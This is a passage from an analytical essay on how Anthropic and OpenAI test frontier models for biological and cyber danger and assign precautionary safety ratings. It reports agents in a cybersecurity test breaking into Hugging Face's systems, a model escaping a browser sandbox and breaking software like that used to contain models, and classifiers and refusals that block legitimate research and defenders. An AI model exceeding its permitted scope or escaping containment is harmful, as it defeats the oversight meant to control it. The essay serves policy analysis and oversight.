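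Almost any improvement in elicitation is worth a three-day delay, which adds about 3 per cent to a three-month interval. Doubling the interval to six months is a bigger concession. It makes sense for a model far below a threshold, since six months of better prompting probably won't close a large gap, whereas a rushed test can be badly wrong on the day it is finished. A model close to a threshold could cross it with a few months of improvements. Stein-Perlman thought six months was fine for the time being, but once models were closer to being dangerous, he would be uncomfortable with a developer relying on a test from the last six months instead of testing the final model before release. He acknowledged that testing before release is costly, causes delays and gives developers a reason to rush.

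The longer interval is also a poor remedy for the omissions Anthropic disclosed. Studies with human volunteers may need months, but adding step-by-step reasoning and repeated sampling to an automated test takes far less time. A developer could run its automated tests on every new model, using a fixed list of elicitation techniques, and keep the six-month cycle for slower work. Anthropic's other remedy, tracking elicitation gaps systematically, addresses the problem more directly.

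### What a caveat should contain

Anthropic kept its classification and added a two-sentence caveat, with one sentence about the missing techniques and one giving its judgement of the risk. Two proposals call for much more than this.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. A developer that wants to show an existing model is safe assumes that it has considered every relevant threat, that a model which fails the test tasks would also fail the dangerous ones, and that its testers brought out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer may be able to defend the last assumption where the danger is human misuse, if its testers have advantages over the public, such as fine-tuning and a model without safety training. They see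 no way yet to defend it for a model that might act on its own, because testers would have to find the true limit of its abilities.

Forecasts about future models need further assumptions, including that warning signs will appear early enough in training computation for the next scheduled test to catch them. Anthropic's sixfold buffer depended on this assumption. Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody can robustly justify it, because no method exists to predict how large the gap between warning signs and dangerous capabilities will be, or whether there will be one. Anthropic also conceded that its techniques did not allow confident predictions about the buffer.

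*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers publish a model's measured capability as a lower bound and disclose the elicitation conditions. People who build on the model would then know what the developer had tried. The paper also proposes giving independent testers the resources to try what the developer did not.

A caveat that satisfied both proposals would include the model version, the test dates, the techniques used and the known omissions. It would also include the direction and likely size of the error, with evidence, the remaining distance to the threshold, and the assumptions that connect the test to the real danger. It should also list the events that would reopen the decision, which neither proposal spells out. Anthropic's disclosure covered the omissions and implied the direction of the error.

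For a case like Anthropic's, the caveat might read as follows. All the figures and test details are invented, because Anthropic published none.

> We classify this model as ASL-2. It scored 30 per cent on 200 written biology questions, and our warning line is 60 per cent. We tested a helpful-only version of the released model from 2 to 20 September 2024, taking one answer per question and not asking for step-by-step reasoning. Attackers can use repeated sampling and step-by-step reasoning, so the score is probably too low and should be treated as a lower bound. We reran 50 randomly chosen questions with step-by-step reasoning and ten answers each, from which a second model picked the best. The model scored 41 per cent on these, with a 95 per cent interval of 27 to 55. We did not try web search or fine-tuning on biology. We assume that a model which fails these questions could not guide a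 novice through the laboratory work. We have not shown that the warning line lies a factor of six in effective compute below the threshold. This classification expires on 20 March 2025, or sooner if effective compute rises fourfold or any rerun gives an interval that includes 60 per cent. If it expires before we finish a new assessment, we will apply ASL-3 safeguards until we do.

In this example the upper end of the interval is 55 per cent, 5 points below the warning line, so the developer can keep the classification. If the rerun had scored 47 per cent, the interval would have reached about 61 and the classification would have expired at once. The model could also score above 55 per cent with web search or fine-tuning, which the developer did not try. A stricter developer would add a margin for these methods, and might then have to give up the classification.

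### Whether a caveat changes anything

Without its last paragraph, the sample would not change the model's classification, safeguards or customers. A sceptic can say the same of Anthropic's disclosure. Under Version 1.0, if it became apparent that Anthropic had under-elicited a deployed model and that the model could pass the evaluations, Anthropic would stop deploying it to new customers and look for serious risks among existing ones. But this rule applied only once someone had shown that it could, so Anthropic could admit that its tests were weak and still wait until the next scheduled round to find out whether the model could pass.

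Barnett and Thiergart answer this objection by proposing a penalty. They argue that evaluators should still run tests whose assumptions they can't justify, because the results are informative, but that developers should not use those results to argue that a model is safe. Regulation could forbid further development if a developer doesn't list its assumptions or if outside experts find the justifications inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart believe that developers can't currently justify many of the assumptions, so a strict version of the rule could immediately halt work on the most advanced models. The penalty would also give developers less reason to look for and report their own omissions, as Anthropic did voluntarily.

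The proposal also needs reviewers. In the discussion of Stein-Perlman's post, an Anthropic employee said they knew of no third party that could currently audit the company's compliance. A METR employee agreed that METR had limited capacity but said the bigger bottleneck was the companies' willingness to share access and information.

Riegler and colleagues argue that a caveat can matter even if the developer's own decision stays the same, because other people rely on the published figure. A company that builds a product on the model might run the missing tests itself, but Anthropic's disclosure was too vague to identify them.

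Anthropic could reply that its review changed its practice. In version 2.0, Anthropic committed to considering what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting, and to basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and refusing less. These minimum requirements do not include best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting. The new version also required Anthropic to treat a model as above a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it, so admitting weak elicitation could now count against classifying the model as below the threshold.

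## Claude Opus 4 and the decision to assume a threshold was crossed

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never applied to a model before. Its tests had not established whether the model was dangerous enough to need them, and under its policy that uncertainty was a reason not to give the model the lower classification.

### The "act as though" rule

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company could keep a model at ASL-2 only if it showed that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Anthropic counted a technique as widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use it without confidential information or a lot of custom infrastructure. The company therefore had to account for improvements outsiders might make in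 the months after testing, either through Anthropic's fine-tuning products or after stealing the model.

Staff made this case in a written report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether it was good enough. Both also run the company that would pay for stronger safeguards. If they rejected the case, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would apply the ASL-3 safeguards and assess the model further to confirm that it did not need ASL-4. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipates a long period in which it can't show that models are close to a threshold but also can't rule out that they have crossed it.

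### The biology tests

The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic measured this help against what people could do with the tools available in 2023. Its own tests concentrated on biology.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes the tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released with it. Anthropic gave the models tools, used helpful-only versions where it had them, and revised its prompts after studying failures. It also tested several snapshots from training and gave the decision-makers the best score any of them achieved, which protected against relying on an unusually weak snapshot. On one virology task, the finished models did better than the helpful-only versions, so testing only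 those versions would have understated the finished models' abilities.

In the most realistic test, groups of eight to ten volunteers had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group scored 25±13 per cent on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42±11, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63±13. Anthropic divided the assisted groups' scores by the internet-only group's score and reported an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. It considered an uplift of up to 2.8 acceptable and expected significant additional risk at 5 or above.

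Opus 4 was therefore in the acceptable zone, but Anthropic judged the result too close to the line to rule out ASL-3. The error bars support that judgement. If the errors in the two groups are independent, they combine to about ±1.4 on Opus 4's uplift, giving a range of roughly 1.1 to 3.9. The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives 0.7 to 2.7, just inside the acceptable zone. These ranges are rough, because the groups were small and both ratios depend on the same uncertain score for the internet group.

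The trial also could not have put Opus 4 above the upper line. With the internet group at 25 per cent, even a perfect score in the assisted group would have meant only a fourfold uplift. Anthropic had an alternative line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if this means the difference between the two scores, the trial could have produced at most 0.75. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and found a trial of this kind only at Anthropic.

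| Test | Anthropic's bar | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with volunteers | Up to 2.8 acceptable, 5 or more significant risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out ASL-3, above 80% indicates it | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Expert level on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
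| Four public tests of laboratory biology | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Near on three |
| Evading DNA synthesis screening | A workable design that also evades screening | Not reached | Not reached |

On the two long virology tasks, Opus 4 used tools to work through a realistic project, and the scores allowed for five attempts. Anthropic had left such repeated sampling out of some of its 2024 tests. Opus 4 passed the upper bar on one task and scored in the middle zone on the other, where Anthropic's rules called for more evaluation. Specialists from Deloitte spent three days questioning the models. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process, although both models still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

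The results of the remaining tests were less alarming or hard to use. On the knowledge questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than two earlier Claude models, but people had graded the answers by hand and Anthropic considered the scoring unreliable. The virology questions with images could no longer rule anything out, because the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already beaten the experts. On the public laboratory tests, Opus 4 was well below human level at reading scientific figures. Anthropic ran those tests without search or bioinformatics software, so the scores may be too low.

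### A caveat for the smaller model

Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, although the evidence had gaps. Both of its virology scores were in the middle zone. The volunteers had also used an earlier snapshot that Anthropic described as probably less capable than the released model, so their result was stale. Anthropic planned further analysis and said it did not expect this to change the classification.

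That expectation is reasonable because the earlier snapshot's result was well below the threshold. To reach an uplift of 2.8, a group using the released Sonnet 4 would have needed to score 70 per cent, which is 28 points more than the group with the earlier snapshot and 7 more than the group with Opus 4. Deloitte's specialists also found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already classified as ASL-2.

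For Opus 4, the rule also required Anthropic to rule out ASL-4, which concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes. Anthropic relied partly on a set of questions about creative biological engineering. Opus 4 averaged 0.45±0.08 and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.41±0.1, which Anthropic took as weak evidence against a large advance. Opus 4 would have scored 0.81 if Anthropic had counted the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker could not tell which answer was right. That is a good reason when the attacker is a novice, but a state programme with its own experts might be able to pick out the better answers. Opus 4 also scored clearly below the bar on four of six computational biology tests, and an outside expert found it about as capable as a helpful-only version of Sonnet 3.7.

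### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic said it had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold but could not rule it out. It called the ASL-3 classification precautionary and provisional. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold, and that the company might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the baseline protections were enough.

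The test results were not the only reason for the decision. After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them and to start improving them in use. *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the launch announcement, presents the decision as one that the policy allowed, but it also says that the policy requires the higher standard when Anthropic has not determined that a model is far enough below a threshold. If Opus 4 had scored as low as Sonnet 4, Anthropic might still have released it under ASL-3, so outsiders can't tell how much the scores mattered.

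Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that Anthropic's modelling suggested "this might be possible".

### The safeguards

The main new protection was a set of classifiers, which are separate language models that read users' requests and Claude's answers. They block a narrow class of material about biological weapons as it appears. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and harmless conversations. They target universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably get past a model's defences, because an attacker would need help over many exchanges. When Anthropic reran its harmful biology prompts with the classifiers on, the classifiers blocked every harmful answer Opus 4 had given. Anthropic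 supports the classifiers with slower monitoring, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and a process for fixing weaknesses within days or weeks.

Anthropic also described more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. For example, two people must authorise access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data make it harder to copy such large files unnoticed. On 14 May, shortly before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply, in what it called a minor revision. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the revision extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised.

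The protections also had a large gap, which limited how much the precautionary classification could reduce risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic later disclosed that the classifiers had not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms.

### The argument from unequal errors

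A rule like Anthropic's makes sense if the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let p be the probability that the model is above the threshold. Let M be the cost of missing this and leaving the model with weaker safeguards, and F the cost of applying stronger safeguards to a model that doesn't need them. The developer should classify the model higher when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as p > F / (M + F). If M is much larger than F, a small probability is enough.

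To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that F, the cost of unnecessary safeguards, is $50 million in engineering, computation and blocked research. If the model is above the threshold, there is a 3 per cent chance that someone will use it in an attack causing $70 billion of damage. The safeguards would prevent half of such attacks, saving $1.05 billion on average. Subtracting their $50 million cost gives an M of $1 billion. The cut-off for p is therefore 50 / 1,050, or about 4.8 per cent.

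The model scored 41 per cent on a test with a threshold of 60 per cent. The developer models its uncertainty about the model's true ability as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. The threshold is 1.9 standard deviations above the score, so p, the probability that the model's true ability is above the threshold, is about 3 per cent. The expected cost of missing a dangerous model is $30 million, which is less than the $48.5 million expected cost of needless safeguards, so the developer keeps the lower classification.

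Then the developer learns that the testers used weak prompting and adds 5 points to the score, raising it to 46. The threshold is now 1.4 standard deviations away, and p rises to about 8 per cent. The expected cost of a miss rises to $80 million, while that of needless safeguards falls to $46 million. The developer should now classify the model higher, although its score is still 14 points below the threshold.

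Poor elicitation can change the answer even if the developer doesn't know how many points to add to the score. If doubts about the prompting raise the standard deviation from 10 to 13 points and the score stays at 41, p is already about 7 per cent. A caveat that the true score may be higher should therefore affect the decision, unless the developer has already accounted for that uncertainty.

### Guessing the probability

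Nobody can measure p, so a developer could reasonably arrive at 3 per cent or 8 per cent from the same results. Anthropic says it is unsure how uplift in a trial translates into real-world uplift, and relies on a probabilistic model for its best estimates. Experts also disagree about how far a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical laboratory skill that is hard to put into words, would hold a novice back. Soon after the launch, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examined whether such tests capture the danger at all.

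A developer that can't choose between several values of p can use their average, because expected losses rise in proportion to p. If its staff find 3 and 8 per cent equally plausible, the average is 5.5 per cent, which is above the cut-off in the example. Anthropic's rule uses no numbers and depends instead on whether anyone has shown that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold. But the policy doesn't specify how unlikely that must be, so someone still has to decide.

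The estimate of M can cause more trouble. If the attack in the example would cost $7 trillion, as a severe pandemic might, the cut-off falls to about 0.05 per cent. The developer would then need to be more than 99.95 per cent sure that a model was below the threshold, and no existing test could provide that certainty. A developer could accept this and put inexpensive safeguards on every capable model. Anthropic did not go that far, and left Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 even though two of its virology scores were in the middle zone.

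The developer also bears most of F, while the public would bear most of M. A company that weighs only its own losses will set the cut-off too high, which is a reason for outsiders to check the decision.

### Blocked research

Classifiers sometimes block legitimate work, and biologists and doctors ask far more questions about pathogens than terrorists do. In a hypothetical case where 10 of a million biology questions come from attackers, classifiers that block nine of those and one in a thousand of the rest would block about 1,000 legitimate questions to stop nine malicious ones. If some of the blocked questions come from people developing vaccines, the safeguards could slow defences against the same threat. In the earlier example, with p at 8 per cent, the answer would change back to the lower classification if the safeguards cost more than $84 million.

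Anthropic acknowledges that false positives are inevitable. It expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic, but the activation report gives no rate. Vetted organisations can obtain exemptions from certain classifier actions if they have an established relationship with Anthropic, basic security measures and a record of following its usage policy. A large pharmaceutical company will therefore probably qualify more easily than a new laboratory or a student. The exemptions lower F without removing it, and if a developer published its false positive rate, others could estimate what remains.

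### When every model is a precaution

People outside the company should be able to learn something about a model from its classification. If a developer applies ASL-3 to each new model because it can't rule out the danger, the label mostly reflects the state of the developer's tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the announcement of the rewritten policy, reports a problem of this kind. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. But it often knew only that its models had approached a threshold, and this uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

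The label was still informative in May 2025, when it separated Opus 4 from Sonnet 4. As late as September, Anthropic applied the classifiers only to the Opus 4 family. A developer can also state separately which safeguards it applies and what its evidence supports. Anthropic did this for Opus 4 by calling the classification provisional and publishing most of the scores. OpenAI has made similar precautionary decisions. The practice would be more useful if developers also said what result would lead them to lower a classification, which Anthropic did only in general terms.

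### Safeguards that do not exist yet

The argument favours caution when F is small, as it was for Opus 4. Anthropic had begun preparing the safeguards before it tested the model, and later said that it had implemented ASL-3 at reasonable cost. At a higher threshold, the right safeguards may not exist. Version 2.2 allowed faster interim measures, such as blocking some answers or using a weaker model for one subject. If these could not provide enough protection, Anthropic would have to withdraw the model, or delete its weights if the problem was security. It would also have to pause training of models at least as capable until it had the required security.

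Suppose that withdrawing a model costs $5 billion, and that proper protection would save $10.5 billion, ten times as much as in the earlier example, if the model is above the threshold. The cut-off is 5 / 10.5, or about 48 per cent. Under the same formula that justified caution at 8 per cent, the developer could release a model with a 40 per cent chance of being above a more dangerous threshold. The developer also has a strong reason to conclude that its tests rule out the danger, or to define the next safeguards so that they are easy to meet.

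Developers can reduce F by building safeguards before they need them, as Anthropic did after Sonnet 3.7, and by using partial measures, which the formula leaves out because it assumes a choice between two levels. Neither solves the problem if one company can't build the safeguards alone. In 2026 Anthropic cited a RAND report that described the strongest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". The company separated what it would do by itself from what it recommended for the whole industry, and stopped promising to meet the higher standards regardless of what its competitors did. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI considers honesty about such constraints better than commitments a company won't follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

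### What later evidence showed

Later evidence neither confirmed nor reversed the classification of Opus 4. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) still called the decision precautionary and still relied mainly on the planning trial. It also described a 2024 laboratory pilot in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with an earlier version of Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign that Claude helped, but all the participants did surprisingly well, so a lack of tacit knowledge may be a weaker barrier than many experts had suggested. The pilot was too small and its procedures too easy to settle either point, and Anthropic was helping to fund a larger study.

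By February 2026 Anthropic described biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of its quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. A larger laboratory study also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models had appeared before it was finished.

Anthropic no longer treats the safeguards as provisional. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps a similar threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections for models that reach that threshold. Specific measures may change, but Anthropic says their replacements will be at least as robust.

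## OpenAI's precautionary ratings and its worst-case tests of gpt-oss

In July 2025, OpenAI followed Anthropic's example and treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer, as High in biology without having shown that it was. In August it released gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download. OpenAI tested the larger one much harder than it had tested ChatGPT agent and argued that the model was below High.

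### Test results under the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model is rated High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is rated Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is developing a Critical one. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 provided.

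OpenAI wants its tests to approximate everything an attacker could get out of a model. Its testers use the most capable settings, the best scaffolds available and a version that almost never refuses. They also match their effort to the access outsiders will have, so they fine-tune a model if OpenAI plans to release its weights. OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capabilities and says it accounts for this uncertainty, but the framework sets no margin for it.

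The framework also sets no deadline for retesting. OpenAI promised to follow new techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed", whereas Anthropic had a six-month limit. A major change in access, such as releasing the weights, calls for a new assessment. If OpenAI itself fine-tunes a model it has already rated below High, the new version ordinarily needs no extra safeguards unless OpenAI has reason to suspect a significant jump in capability.

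Each automated test has an indicative threshold, a score fixed in advance at which a model may have reached a given capability level. For several biology tests, this is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Reaching it doesn't settle the rating, because the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, also weighs other evidence, including how sound the tests were. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a slower investigation, such as a laboratory study. If the automated scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may choose not to investigate further.

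OpenAI's framework has no equivalent of Anthropic's rule that a model counts as above a threshold unless the company shows otherwise, so a precautionary rating at OpenAI is a matter of judgement. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms, only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review a decision, and the board can reverse it.

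The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the new research categories for risks such as sandbagging, but doubted that OpenAI had a real plan for models that undermine their own safeguards.

### High in biology

OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was applying the High safeguards as a precaution. Like Anthropic, it had prepared in advance. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that in June 2025 the company described how it was strengthening safeguards, expanding tests, consulting outside experts and adding security controls as its models approached the High level.

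More than a year later, the rating was still precautionary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of whether its new flagship model had the practical knowledge that novices lack. Astra refused many of the questions, so OpenAI gives two versions of each score, the second of which counts every refusal as a success.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Score | Score with refusals as successes |
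|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Whether Astra passes the tacit knowledge test depends on how refusals are counted. The test has 60 questions, so the two scores correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers. The difference is the 16 questions that Astra refused or only partly answered. It would have needed 10 of those 16 to reach the threshold. It answered about 86 per cent of the other questions correctly, so it would probably have done so unless the refused questions were much harder. METR's 2024 guidelines also allow evaluators to count refusals as successes. This deliberately gives a high estimate, which suits a test meant to rule out a capability,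 but testing a version of the model that didn't refuse would have given a more exact one.

Astra therefore passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI thinks two of those three may be saturated (too easy for the best models). OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat the model as High, but added that laboratory studies with human volunteers might change that conclusion. The written tests can no longer show that a leading model is below the High level, and they can't show that a novice would succeed in a laboratory either.

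OpenAI ruled out the Critical level in biology for Astra. A model at that level could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat or complete the whole process without people. OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction, three of them new, and reported the best score from either the released model or a helpful-only version. Astra came closest to the threshold on a test of whether modified virus shells would package correctly, scoring 0.528 against an indicative threshold of 0.600. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and set those for the three new tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

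This rule-out is less secure than it looks. OpenAI says the scores are lower bounds, but it reports no allowance for better elicitation before comparing them with thresholds that it expects to revise. Some low scores are weak evidence of low capability. On a test that OpenAI was about to retire, Astra scored zero at picking out which of five proteins would bind to a target, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6 per cent. The test could also inflate scores, because a label in the software let some earlier checkpoints infer that each set contained exactly one right answer.

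### High in cybersecurity

In February 2026 OpenAI applied the same kind of precaution to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. The High level covers models that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI's automated tests for this level included its own hacking exercises and CVE-Bench, a public set of known software flaws. By September it had retired both because the best models had saturated them.

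OpenAI soon extended the safeguards to other products. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published in March, describes the first general-purpose model to have them and says that they build on those for GPT-5.3-Codex. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said that the company was treating all three models in a new family as High in both cybersecurity and biology. These included Luna, the cheapest and fastest, so a High rating no longer distinguished OpenAI's strongest new model from its weakest.

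The harder decision was now whether a model had reached Critical. OpenAI placed the GPT-5.6 family below it because, in its tests, the two larger models could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves. This argument relies on the models' failures, so its strength depends on how well the tests elicited their capabilities.

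In August OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer requests from security researchers. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026), OpenAI's researchers had used it to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome that an attacker could combine to escape the browser's protective sandbox. OpenAI still rated the model High, not Critical. A Critical model must be able to do such work without human intervention, and these results came from people using the model. But an attacker can direct a model too, so one rated below Critical may still do much of what makes a Critical model dangerous.

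### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of preliminary tests and expert opinion. Under the framework, a model is Critical if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working exploits. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

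By 1 September, 25 days after the precautionary rating, further testing had given OpenAI more evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) drops the caveat and says that the company believes the model meets the threshold.

OpenAI first had to repair some of the tests. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which asks a model to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra had probably seen some of these flaws in training. In one run it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from 2024 and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two previously unreported flaws. On another benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, OpenAI found that the public marking program could not always trace a flaw to its source,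 which artificially capped scores, so it added a second check.

The most direct evidence came from tests on real software. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as helpers. They watched but offered no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had broken out of a widely used browser. The specialists found that this build lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started with an ordinary user account and took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

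Irregular, the security company that had worked with AISI on token budgets, also tested Astra. It found a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's other tests also showed.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular: attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular: long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| OpenAI: breaking software like that used to contain its models | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
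| Reverse engineering programs, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |

But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A developer that wanted to keep the lower rating could have cited that result, which resembles the one that kept GPT-5.6 below Critical two months earlier. OpenAI's own successes outweigh these failures, which may only reflect the test conditions. For instance, Astra had no access to the public internet in Irregular's tests, while OpenAI's specialists gave it web access.

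One browser and one operating system fall short of the definition, which requires flaws of every severity level in "many" critical systems. OpenAI therefore had to judge that a model able to break these two could break many others. That seems reasonable, because both are among the better-defended programs in common use, and Irregular also reported serious flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases.

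The biology rating stayed precautionary for more than a year, while the cybersecurity rating became definite within a month. OpenAI can let a model attack real software in a closed laboratory and see whether the attack works. It has no such test for biological weapons and must rely on written questions and harmless experiments.

### What the Critical rating cost

A Critical rating restricts OpenAI much more than a High one. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. The breach, which did not involve Astra, happened in July, when agents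 taking one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

After the breach, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks, then continued smaller projects under stricter controls. From 7 August it paused any internal use of Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August. Four days later it announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

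This is mixed evidence on whether a company will avoid a rating that would hurt its business. OpenAI gave its flagship model the highest rating and accepted delays. But it also designed the safeguards and judged them sufficient, and *Path to Astra* gives no general standard that outsiders could use to check that judgement. It says only that safeguards at this level must cover malicious users and a model that takes harmful actions nobody authorised.

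The safeguards are substantial. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints, isolated its test environments and monitored everything the model did with tools, including its written reasoning. For the public release, it trained the model to refuse more harmful requests and added a monitor that can stop an agent partway through a task. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin estimates that the new monitoring requires about 20 per cent more computation.

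The cybersecurity safeguards also hinder defenders. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to demonstrate that a flaw was exploitable, which security teams often need to do before deciding what to fix first. With Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted users, it completed 92 per cent. The biology safeguards interfered much less with legitimate use. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, found that Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3 per cent of harmless ones, down from 99 per cent. Ordinary users would probably see a different rate of refusals, but figures like these let outsiders estimate how much a precaution restricts legitimate use.

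In November, OpenAI gave a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, the Critical rating. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox and to help develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI limited the model to a small group of vetted customers. Later that month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company was holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it met OpenAI's safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release, but it says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

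### Fine-tuning gpt-oss for the worst case

All of these safeguards depend on OpenAI running the model on its own computers. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss can train it to stop refusing requests, and OpenAI can't monitor what they ask or close their accounts. A precautionary High rating would therefore have meant not releasing the weights, so OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model.

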